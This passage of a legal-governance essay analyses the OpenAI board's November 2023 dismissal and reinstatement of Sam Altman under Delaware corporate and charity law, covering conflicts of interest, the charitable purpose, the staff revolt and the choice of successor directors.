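Foley & Lardner, writing shortly after the events, thought it unclear whether the board had consulted anyone and suspected that any consultation was cursory. Toner's reference to a legal team shows that the directors had lawyers, but not what the directors asked or how the lawyers replied.

Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that the board was accused in testimony at the 2026 trial of following bad legal advice when it fired Altman. The experts she consulted were more inclined to blame poor governance. Rimon partner Mark Franco told Law360 that nonprofit boards have broad discretion over executive appointments but should support their decisions with due diligence and internal policies. He also stressed clear employment agreements, which settle in advance what happens when a board and an executive fall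 out.

The directors would be easier to defend if the fault lay in their lawyers' advice rather than in their own poor governance. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on a competent lawyer, even one who turns out to be mistaken, and Delaware courts look favorably on boards that take independent advice. But if the directors never considered how the staff would respond, they cannot defend that failure by citing a legal opinion on another subject.

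In *Van Gorkom*, Trans Union's lawyer reportedly told the directors that the law did not require an outside valuation before they sold the company. The court agreed but gave the advice no weight as a defence, because the directors still did not know what the company was worth.

Most of what went wrong at OpenAI was likewise outside a lawyer's field. A lawyer can advise on whether four signatures are enough and what a board may safely publish about an executive's honesty, but predicting whether hundreds of engineers will follow their chief executive to Microsoft requires someone who knows the engineers. So I find the practitioners' explanation more convincing than the one offered in court.

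Press reports from the weeks after the crisis suggest that an outside lawyer told the directors to say little in public. This is sound advice in an ordinary dismissal, because detailed accusations invite a defamation suit. But the OpenAI directors were competing with Altman for the loyalty of the staff, and silence put them at a disadvantage. They could have said little in public and still explained their decision to Murati and Nadella in private.

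Relying on bad legal advice might spare the four directors personal liability, but it would not make a defective vote valid, such as a consent signed in the wrong order.

Toner and McCauley might also have trouble proving what the lawyers said. A director who relies on legal advice as a defence usually has to disclose it. If the lawyers were acting for OpenAI, the attorney-client privilege belongs to OpenAI, and its current leaders decide whether to waive it. Since Toner and McCauley have left the board, they could need OpenAI's consent to use their best evidence.

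### The alleged conflicts of interest

Foley & Lardner saw no sign in the available reports that any director stood to gain personally at the corporation's expense. Others have been more suspicious, mainly of three of the four directors. Their suspicions matter most for the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board, because that step needed all four votes.

D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran an app called Poe that let people use chatbots from several AI companies and build their own. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced customised versions of ChatGPT that users could make, and a store to distribute them. This plainly competed with Poe, and ten days later D'Angelo signed the papers dismissing Altman. Reid Hoffman had left the board to avoid conflicts of this kind, so it was fair to ask why D'Angelo had stayed.

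The timing is the only real evidence against D'Angelo. Dismissing Altman would not have cancelled the new product, and Poe itself offered OpenAI's models, so damage to OpenAI could have hurt Quora as well. His colleagues knew that he ran Quora. Altman's side accepted him on the successor board, which would have been odd if they believed he had acted to protect his business. The overlap was a good reason for him to stay out of decisions about competing products, but it is a poor explanation for his vote to remove Altman.

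The case against Toner has two parts, and the more popular part is weaker. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Open Philanthropy also gave the founding grant to the Georgetown centre that employed her. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, as Sutskever confirmed under questioning by Eddy. Toner's October 2023 paper, *Decoding Intentions*, compared Anthropic favourably, for its caution in holding back its chatbot, with the rush that followed ChatGPT.

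To establish a conflict, a challenger would have to show that Toner depended on someone who wanted Altman gone, or that she would profit from his removal herself. A former employer's marriage falls far short of that. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that even friendship with an interested person is normally not enough. The link through her employer's funding is more substantial, but no evidence has emerged that Open Philanthropy cared who ran OpenAI or put any pressure on her. According to Sutskever, after the dismissal she supported a short-lived proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but this proves little about her motives beforehand.

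The more serious point is that Altman had been trying to remove Toner, so dismissing him protected her own seat. Foley & Lardner suggest, only as a hypothetical, that the directors might similarly have acted to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc. Toner said that the dispute over her paper arose in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire Altman, and that what mattered was his alleged dishonesty, not his dislike of the paper. If her timeline is right, his campaign against her cannot have started those discussions. It may still have hardened her view, but a director who is offended by a lie can also be right that it is a reason for dismissal.

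Shared beliefs about AI did not give the supposed bloc of directors a financial interest, and charities choose directors who believe in the cause. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as quoted by Fortune (2023). Her statement is weak evidence because any director would say the same. But Sutskever had at one point supported her leaving the board, so he is hard to fit into a faction organised around her.

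Sutskever had the most obvious personal grievance. He worked under Altman and, according to Hagey, began looking for a way to replace him after Altman promised both him and Jakub Pachocki that they could set the direction of research. A court might ask whether he voted as a director or as an executive who was losing an internal contest. He also had a financial reason not to remove Altman, because his equity would fall in value if the company broke up, although he testified that he was not worried about losing it that weekend.

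A grudge can amount to bad faith if it is the real reason for a decision. Sutskever's grudge is hard to separate from the reason he gave, because he resented Altman for telling two people conflicting things. The three independent directors also knew his position in the company and could discount his views accordingly. *New Things Have Come To Light*, a commentary on the deposition, points out that all three agreed with the dismissal. They were not Sutskever's subordinates, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he controlled them.

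### What else the board could have done

The directors had several alternatives to an immediate dismissal, all of them with drawbacks.

| Course | What it offered | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning Kwon and the other witnesses first | First-hand answers on disputed episodes | A risk of alerting Altman with every call |
| Giving Altman written demands and a deadline | His side of the story, and a record if he refused | Time for him to seek votes, and more reliance on reports the directors distrusted |
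| An outside inquiry while he stayed in post | Findings from people with no stake in the result | Months of delay, with witnesses who feared him |
| Paid leave during an outside inquiry | Freer witnesses and an easier way back | Uncertainty during the share sale, and perhaps the same revolt |
| Recruiting experienced directors first | Colleagues who had handled a dismissal before | More people in the secret, and possibly the loss of the majority |

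Market Basket's directors wrote a list of concerns and then suspended their chief executive, which made their eventual decision much easier to defend. But their chief executive could not vote them down. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman would have received a formal list of demands while they still held two of the six votes, and Sutskever's support was not firm.

Paid leave would have needed the same procedure as dismissal, so the directors would still have faced a confrontation. But it might have been easier to explain to the staff, because the board could have said it was investigating instead of announcing a verdict without published reasons. Toner said that many employees were afraid of Altman and of retaliation. They would have found it easier to speak to an investigator while he was away from the office, which is also a reason not to have left him in charge during an inquiry.

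An outside inquiry would have taken time. WilmerHale's later review did not finish until March 2024. A similar delay in the autumn of 2023 would probably have held up the employees' share sale, and the directors could easily have faced the threat of resignations anyway.

Recruiting directors was the slowest course. With one new director, four votes would still have been a majority of seven, but with two the group would have needed a fifth vote. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, even a single recruit would also have had to sign the written consent dismissing Altman. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that companies do better with larger boards and a mix of experience. That is good advice for a board in quiet times, but by October 2023 the directors had left three seats empty for months and had probably lost the chance to fill them without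 a struggle over Altman.

TheZvi argues that, if Hagey's reporting is accurate, either the directors had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. Going by the table, they could also be telling the truth and still have been free to suspend him first. I think paid leave with an outside inquiry was their best option, provided they briefed Murati and Microsoft properly on the first day. They were entitled to choose differently, because the business judgment rule exists largely so that directors don't have to pick the option that looks best in hindsight.

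## Whether the removal served the charitable purpose

When the four directors signed the papers on 16 November, they could reasonably expect that replacing Altman would serve OpenAI's charitable purpose. That expectation was much harder to defend four days later, because most of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft and do the same work there. A Delaware court would intervene only against a palpable threat to the charitable purpose, so it would need to know what that purpose was. OpenAI has stated its purpose in several ways, and only some of those statements bind its directors.

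### The purpose clause and its amendment

The certificate OpenAI filed in December 2015 gives the charity the specific purpose of funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Under this clause, the technology was to benefit the public and OpenAI would try to open source it "when applicable", but the clause does not mention safety.

OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation on 23 April 2020, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025). The new purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", was in force when the board removed Altman in November 2023, although Aprill and colleagues were still quoting the old one in March 2024.

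The amendment made it easier for directors to justify halting a research project. Under the 2015 wording, a director would have had to explain how stopping research counted as funding it. The purpose in the 2020 wording is an outcome, so preventing a harmful system serves it as directly as building a good one.

The 2015 terms may still govern gifts OpenAI received before 2020. *Not for Private Gain* puts OpenAI's donations at $130.5 million and cites the rule that a charity must use gifts for the purposes for which it received them. An attorney general could try to enforce the 2015 terms on that basis, but this would not invalidate Altman's removal, since a charity that funds research may change its chief executive too.

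OpenAI also described its mission in its annual tax returns, and the wording kept changing (Fortune, 2026). In 2020 the goal was to "advance digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, and in 2021 it was to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The 2022 return added that the AI should benefit humanity "safely", and a later one dropped that word, according to The Fletcher School.

Removing "safely" from the tax return changed nobody's legal duties, because a tax return does not amend a certificate of incorporation. The word would have added little to the certificate anyway, since a system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. But the certificate leaves directors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two careful boards could reach different conclusions.

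### What legal weight the Charter has

The line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, though it sounds more like law than anything in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI describes the Charter as a strategy it had refined over two years.

*Oberly v. Kirby* suggests how a Delaware judge would treat such a document. The father of the quarrelling Kirby siblings wrote in a 1966 letter that he hoped later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. The siblings whom Fred had removed relied on the letter. The Delaware Supreme Court held that it had no legal significance, because the father could have amended the foundation's documents if he had wanted to guarantee his children a place. The court added that the letter might have helped if the certificate had been ambiguous.

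OpenAI likewise could have written the Charter into its certificate in 2020, but the quoted purpose clause adopts the Charter's mission sentence and omits its sentence about fiduciary duty. So the Charter can inform the directors' judgment, and a judge might consult it where the certificate is unclear, but a director does not break the law merely by departing from it.

The certificate does not make clear whether OpenAI has to build AGI itself to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity. The Charter supports both answers. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, a line that OpenAI (2025) quoted to California's attorney general in defence of its restructuring. But it also says OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to succeed, and promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first,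 and help it instead. Nobody claimed in November 2023 that a rival had come that close.

As a description of the law, the OpenAI Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is roughly right about who should benefit but misleading about how, because the directors owe their duties to the corporation. A director who thinks humanity would be safer if a rival had OpenAI's research may argue for sharing it at a board meeting, but she may not send the rival the files herself.

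The Charter had contractual force in the for-profit companies, whose investors and staff had agreed to put it ahead of their own stakes. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company in which employees held interests, warns on its first page that the company may never make a profit. Such an agreement does not define the duties of the nonprofit's directors, but it makes it hard for anyone who signed it to complain that the directors put the mission first.

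### Whether the directors acted over safety

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This seems to conflict with statements by Toner and McCauley, who have often linked the dismissal to safety and the mission.

Toner, though, had already said much the same about the immediate cause. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She also wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In 2024 she rejected the rumour that a technical advance had frightened them (Fortune, 2024).

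Toner and McCauley also explained why trust mattered. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes Toner as saying that the board existed to make sure the public-good mission came "first over profits, investor interests and other things", and that Altman had made this difficult by withholding information. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the business, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (Piedmont Exedra).

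The two positions are compatible. Suppose the lifeboat charity's directors have no complaint about the boat but no longer believe the manager's inspection reports. They dismiss him because they can no longer find out whether the boat is safe, not because they have found it unsafe. A rescue charity needs to know whether its boat is safe.

This dependence on management is greater at an AI company than at most others. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Without a standard test whose result they could ask for, part-time directors rely on managers to tell them what the staff tried, worried about and left out.

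Aprill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from charity law. They argue that removing Altman fulfilled the directors' duties if the directors were losing their ability to supervise him, and so to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. Regulators have since treated safety decisions as decisions about the mission. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the new company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

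The argument's weakness is that it could turn almost any dishonesty into a threat to the mission. If Altman knowingly made a false claim that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a safety review, that bears directly on safety. But telling Sutskever and Pachocki different things about how the company would be run bears on it only loosely, because a badly managed laboratory may make mistakes.

The evidence best fits the view that the directors acted to recover their ability to oversee the company, and cared about oversight largely because of what the company was building. The announcement of 17 November 2023 said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, but did not mention safety. Safety became more prominent in the former directors' later explanations. By May 2024 Toner and McCauley were arguing in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in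 self-governance" could not protect the public without regulation (Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024)). A sceptic could also suggest that they may have found a nobler motive in retrospect, but the board had already raised its concern about oversight when it announced the removal.

### The exchange about destroying the company

In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting between the directors and OpenAI's executives after the dismissal. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

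OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had agreed. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would say yes, but at that point it was "definitely 'No' for me". He told the jury in 2026 that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to prevent the company's destruction (Fortune (2026)).

Toner gave her own account within three weeks of the events. She said an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. She considered this an intimidation tactic and answered that even the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she reasoned that the nonprofit's mission did not "by definition" need the for-profit arm.

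The accounts agree on what she said but differ on what prompted it. Both could be true if the lawyer was at the meeting, or if she made the point twice. The remark sounds indifferent if she was answering executives who feared for their company, but it is a correct statement of the law if she was answering a lawyer who said that letting the company fail was necessarily a breach. No rule requires a charity to keep a subsidiary alive regardless of what the subsidiary does.

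The lawyer's advice, as Toner reports it, was wrong if taken literally. The duty of care does not require directors to resign immediately because a decision has gone badly. The directors had to consider the danger to the company, but they could have responded by finding a better successor, explaining their decision to the staff, or negotiating.

Toner had faced a milder form of the question less than two months before. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that an interviewer asked her on stage whether she would ever use the board's power to stop OpenAI's work on AGI, and that she demurred. Unfortunately, the board did not settle beforehand what would justify such a step, and ended up discussing it with frightened executives during the revolt.

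### The duty to preserve what the charity has

An attorney general arguing that the removal was unlawful would begin with the duty in *Oberly* to protect a charity's assets. Article Fifth of the 2015 certificate dedicates OpenAI's property irrevocably to its purposes. Most of that property was its stake in the business, whose value depended on the staff. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, calls the staff an "irreplaceable labor force".

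The attorney general would add that the staff mattered to the purpose as well as to the price. A charity without researchers, models or computing power could still publish reports about AI, but the Charter says that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Anything that drove out the staff would therefore threaten both the assets and the goals, and *Oberly* forbids threatening either.

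This is a serious argument, but it proves too much if "jeopardizes its assets" covers every risk. The *Oberly* court tolerated a good deal of risk. Fred Kirby had kept the foundation's money largely in one company's shares for much of his tenure, and the court accepted this because the shares had done well. It also held that the possibility of his dying and leaving the foundation to allegedly inexperienced relatives was an inadequate basis for finding a threat.

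Appointing Murati was less risky than that, because she already ran much of OpenAI's technical work. The threat also has to be identifiable when the directors act. On 16 November they had good reason to expect anger and some resignations, but Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job.

A fall in the value of the nonprofit's stake is not the same as harm to its charitable purpose. If the directors had delayed a product for six months of testing and the planned share sale had collapsed, the nonprofit would have been poorer on paper but might have been doing exactly what its certificate of incorporation requires.

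### The freedom to let an enterprise fail

The opposing argument also starts from the certificate, which dedicates the property to a purpose, not a particular business. *Not for Private Gain* states that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". Brockman said in a 2019 interview that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

Suppose a lifeboat charity owns a boatyard that supplies other rescue services and is worth more than the charity's other assets combined. If the directors discover that the yard's boats capsize in heavy seas and that nobody can correct the design, they may close the yard, because keeping it open to preserve its value would use charitable property to endanger the people the charity exists to save.

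But the directors of that charity would need evidence about the boats. Showing that the yard's manager was evasive would not be enough if a new manager could put things right. The directors would also have to consider whether closing the yard would save anyone, since it would not if customers bought the same boats from another builder.

OpenAI's directors had not reached the first of these conclusions. Toner said their goal was to strengthen OpenAI, and nobody on the 2023 board has claimed that the business had become harmful enough to abandon. So this argument cannot have been their reason for dismissing Altman, and at most it could support a refusal to take him back.

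A director who invokes the same purpose clause has to weigh the harm of delaying AI as well as the risks of developing it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, wrote that the directors' beliefs could have set back "the world's path to the tremendous benefits of artificial intelligence", as Robison reports. Khosla had money at stake, but a charity that exists to benefit humanity does have to consider delayed or lost benefits.

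### Three ways it could have ended

The easiest case is the outcome the directors were aiming for, in which OpenAI survived under Murati, Shear or somebody else. Some researchers would have left and the share sale might have fallen through, but the charity would still have controlled a leading AI company, with a chief executive whose reports the board could believe. This outcome is acceptable under both arguments. It was also a realistic prospect on 16 November, so it is the fairest basis for judging the vote. On that basis, the removal was a rational attempt to serve the charitable purpose.

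Even if OpenAI had broken up instead, the four directors could not lawfully have dissolved the nonprofit simply by deciding to. The 2016 bylaws give the members a vote on dissolution and on any disposal of substantially all the assets, and Aprill and colleagues say that such procedures typically require notice to regulators. After paying its debts, the nonprofit would have had to give its remaining assets to another charity, or to a government for a public purpose. Federal tax law requires a clause to that effect, so the obligation should have survived the 2020 amendment.

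Courts enforce rules about where a charity's assets go. Duane Morris' *New Risks for Hospital Boards* (2006) describes how the board of Shorter College in Georgia dissolved its charity and moved the assets to a new corporation. The court ruled against the board because Georgia law allowed a transfer only to an existing corporation in the same general business. Delaware's rules differ, but the short-lived proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic would have raised a related problem. Anthropic had private investors, and OpenAI's directors could not have given them charitable property, even if the directors admired Anthropic's approach to safety.

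A disorderly collapse, with the staff scattering to several rivals, is harder to defend. The nonprofit would have kept some software and contracts but lost most of its influence. By causing this, the directors would have breached their duty to preserve unless they had no reasonable alternative. The charitable purpose could justify it only in something like Sutskever's extreme circumstances, for instance if managers were about to release a system they could not control and refused to stop. The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo falls far short of showing such a danger, and even in those circumstances the directors' first remedy would have been to forbid the release.

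The real threat to OpenAI was the third outcome, in which the staff moved together to Microsoft. Nadella testified that he offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left (California Insider). Microsoft already supplied the computing power. According to *Not for Private Gain*, it also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, though its contract gave it no right to AGI. Microsoft could have rebuilt much of the enterprise within months, under directors who answered to shareholders.

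A staff move to Microsoft would have been the worst result on either argument, because the charity would have lost its capacity and the work would have continued without its supervision. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter for Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to devote itself to safety. Toner's remark was right in general, but it was a poor answer to this threat.

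Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' letter would have meant more if the signatories had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. Their financial interest is a good reason to discount their opinion of Altman, but not their threat to leave, because the company would have lost them whatever their motive.

The directors had one respectable reason to refuse to reinstate Altman. If staff could always restore a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave, they and any company rich enough to hire them would have a veto over the board, and the nonprofit's control would be much weaker the next time it was needed. By Monday 20 November, the directors had to weigh that lasting damage against the immediate loss of nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

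## Whether the board could properly reverse itself and resign

The directors could lawfully take Altman back and give up their seats if they honestly judged that this would serve the charity better than holding out. The evidence suggests that this was their honest judgment. Their choice of successors is easier to criticise, because Altman was discussing candidates with Microsoft's executives by text message, and the new board would have to supervise him and deal with Microsoft.

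### Who had a vote and who could leave

By Monday 20 November, several groups were pressing for Altman's return. None had a vote on who ran OpenAI, but each could withdraw something the organization needed.

| Group | What it could do | Vote on the chief executive or the board |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign together | None, except Sutskever's as a director |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff; restrict computing power | None |
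| Buyers in the share sale | Call off the purchase | None |
| Altman and Brockman | Take the staff with them | None, if their removal was valid |
| Murati and other executives | Refuse to work for the board | None |

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter to the board, and Field puts the number above 750. Murati signed first. The signatories wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They could leave almost at once, since most American employees may resign at any time and California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

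Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they had few chances to sell, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing the equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law. The sale went ahead after Altman's return and closed in February 2024. The chapter gives the valuation as $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

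Employees who leave a start-up usually lose any shares that have not yet vested, which gives them a good reason to stay. Microsoft was ready to make up that loss for OpenAI's employees. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring them and matching their pay and unvested equity at roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The technology news site GeekWire examined more than 200 court documents and found that by the Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

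Nadella testified that this offer was "definitely not my preferred thing". Courthouse News reports that he mainly wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or going to Google or Musk's company xAI. Whatever his motive, the offer weakened the directors. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat and gave Altman much more leverage.

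Microsoft also supplied the computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that the work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do this in November 2023. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the much smaller OpenAI left behind would have depended on Microsoft for its computing.

The directors' silence about their reasons helped Altman's side. On Sunday they issued another statement, calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company, but again gave no examples. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

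### From Murati to Shear

Murati was interim chief executive from Friday to Sunday. On Sunday, Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that she was working to rehire both Altman and Brockman. By then, according to press reports, the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had then let a deadline pass. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". So the settlement on Tuesday was less sudden than it looked from outside.

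Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal did not work. He also offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. As interim chief executive, Murati could hire staff, but the bylaws leave appointing officers to the board, so she could not give Altman his old job back.

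The directors then replaced Murati with Shear, after at least two other technology executives had reportedly turned them down. The board had as much power to replace her as to dismiss Altman, but the staff complained in their letter that the change was "against the best interests of the company". Shear announced an investigation into the dismissal. Two days after his appointment, he was discussing Altman's return with the directors.

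Sutskever signed the staff letter on Monday morning. Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could legally have held out, though, because they still had three of the four votes, enough to decide anything at a properly called meeting. Without Sutskever, they could no longer act by written consent, which requires every director's signature.

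### The talks with Anthropic

Over the weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Almost everything known about this comes from Sutskever's deposition. He remembered a call on which Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and a later call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first.

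Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify, and the talks ended very quickly.

Microsoft may have had a veto over a merger. GeekWire cites an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which lists "Major Decisions", including mergers, that needed approval from a majority of the outside investors, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the money, so there could be no majority without it. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, which is compatible with a veto over mergers. If the memo's terms still applied in 2023, Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could stop the directors from merging the business with a competitor.

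The merger talks suggest that by Monday the directors had already tried the most obvious way to continue the work without Altman. The talks are not evidence of disloyalty, because directors who have lost their management may look for a replacement, and the Charter provides for helping a safety-minded rival in some circumstances.

### What each side gave up

The staff had demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Altman's side had also reportedly wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing. Three of the four directors left and Altman became chief executive again, but D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and the new directors were to have the dismissal investigated.

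Altman had probably hoped for a board seat. On Tuesday morning he told Nadella that the talks looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, another candidate "and you three", a phrase that seems to include Altman. By evening Altman was proposing a board of just Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation.

Microsoft's executives commented on candidates throughout the day. GeekWire later identified the candidates from a less redacted copy of the messages. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Greene, and to Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director. He acknowledged on the witness stand that he did so because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation,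 who joined the board the following March.

Taylor and Summers are not among the names GeekWire attributes to Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "so mercurial" that relying on him was too risky. He warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

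The three-man board was supposed to be temporary. Fortune (2023), citing The Verge, reported that it would appoint a larger board, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, but Microsoft never got a voting seat.

### How the directors elected their successors

Under the 2016 bylaws the members elect the directors, and the directors are the only members. If those rules still applied, the four people whom the staff wanted to be rid of were the only people who could replace them. The exchange could have worked like this:

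1. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as members, elect Taylor and Summers. In writing, three signatures out of four are enough.
2. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner resign as directors, which also ends their membership.
3. D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers are now both the whole board and all the members, and elect any further directors.

Either the old board or the new one could reappoint Altman. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the old board did it, with Sutskever voting in favour.

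The board had to elect new directors before its last member resigned. If all four had resigned on Monday, as the staff demanded, no one would have been left to elect their successors, and someone would probably have had to ask the Court of Chancery to fill the vacancies. The terms announced on 21 November were only an agreement in principle. Until the outgoing directors resigned, they kept their legal powers and could have refused to carry out the agreement.

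Taylor told the jury that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Many charities lawfully let directors choose directors. But it meant that no shareholder or outside member could reject a bad choice, so the charity depended on the departing directors to choose carefully. They could listen to Altman, Nadella or anyone else, but they had to make the decision themselves and could not accept any personal benefit in return for leaving.

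Directors may normally resign at any time, but resigning does not excuse them if they knowingly leave the corporation in the hands of someone who will harm it. In 2013 a Delaware judge allowed a case to continue against independent directors of Puda Coal, whose chairman had allegedly taken its main business for himself. The judge doubted that directors who discovered such conduct could simply quit. Nobody accused Altman of theft, but OpenAI's directors had just said publicly that they could not rely on his word, so they needed to leave some safeguards behind. They left an investigation, a board without him, and one colleague who knew why they had acted.

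### The reversal as a rescue

There is good evidence that OpenAI was in real danger. Murati testified that she had been "concerned about the company completely blowing up" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). On the Monday, she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or Musk. So even if Microsoft had withdrawn its offer, many staff would have had somewhere else to go.

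Murati discussed the dismissal again in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*. She said it had been "potentially catastrophic for the company", that the board had no transition plan, and that OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded if she had not acted as she did. She stood by the feedback on Altman she had given the directors. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* adds that, in hindsight, she would have pressed harder for information and a better plan.

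The interviewer had asked Murati what would have happened without her own actions, so her remark about imploding does not prove that Altman had to come back, although people sometimes cite it as proof. She also contributed to the danger she described by being the first person to sign the letter. She now runs a competitor and has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but she has reason to defend her own conduct.

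It hardly mattered to the directors who had caused the danger. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Her testimony is important evidence of good faith. By Sutskever's account, she had told OpenAI's executives in a meeting that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She was also about to lose her seat, yet she described the reversal as a judgment about the mission. Sutskever told the jury that his own change of mind was "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save OpenAI.

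A court would apply the business judgment rule to the reversal, as it would to the dismissal. A challenge based on conflicts of interest would be weak. Sutskever had valuable equity to protect, but Toner and McCauley had none and gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his seat, but that alone rarely disqualifies a director. The choice was plainly rational, since otherwise most of the staff would likely have continued the same work at Microsoft.

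If the board had discretion to dismiss Altman, it had the same discretion to reinstate him. Anyone who thinks the directors recklessly endangered the company by firing him can hardly blame them for rescuing it by bringing him back four days later.

### The reversal as a surrender

The opposing argument is about control of the charity rather than Altman's job. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that people who stood to gain from the business could not decide how to run it. In November 2023, investors, a commercial partner and employees with shares to sell made the board reverse its most important decision and then replaced most of its members.

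Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". He was arguing his client's case and overstated it, since Microsoft did not get the board it wanted. But Nadella's testimony supports part of the complaint. Nadella had a legal duty to Microsoft's shareholders, and he objected to two candidates because of their links with Microsoft's competitors. A charity might have benefited from a director who knew Google's cloud business and could tell the board whether it was getting a fair deal from Microsoft.

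Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but the directors were negotiating with Altman while he asked Microsoft whether it could "live with" each proposal, and Microsoft stood ready to hire the staff if the talks failed. GeekWire's first article described this as "closer to a shadow veto."

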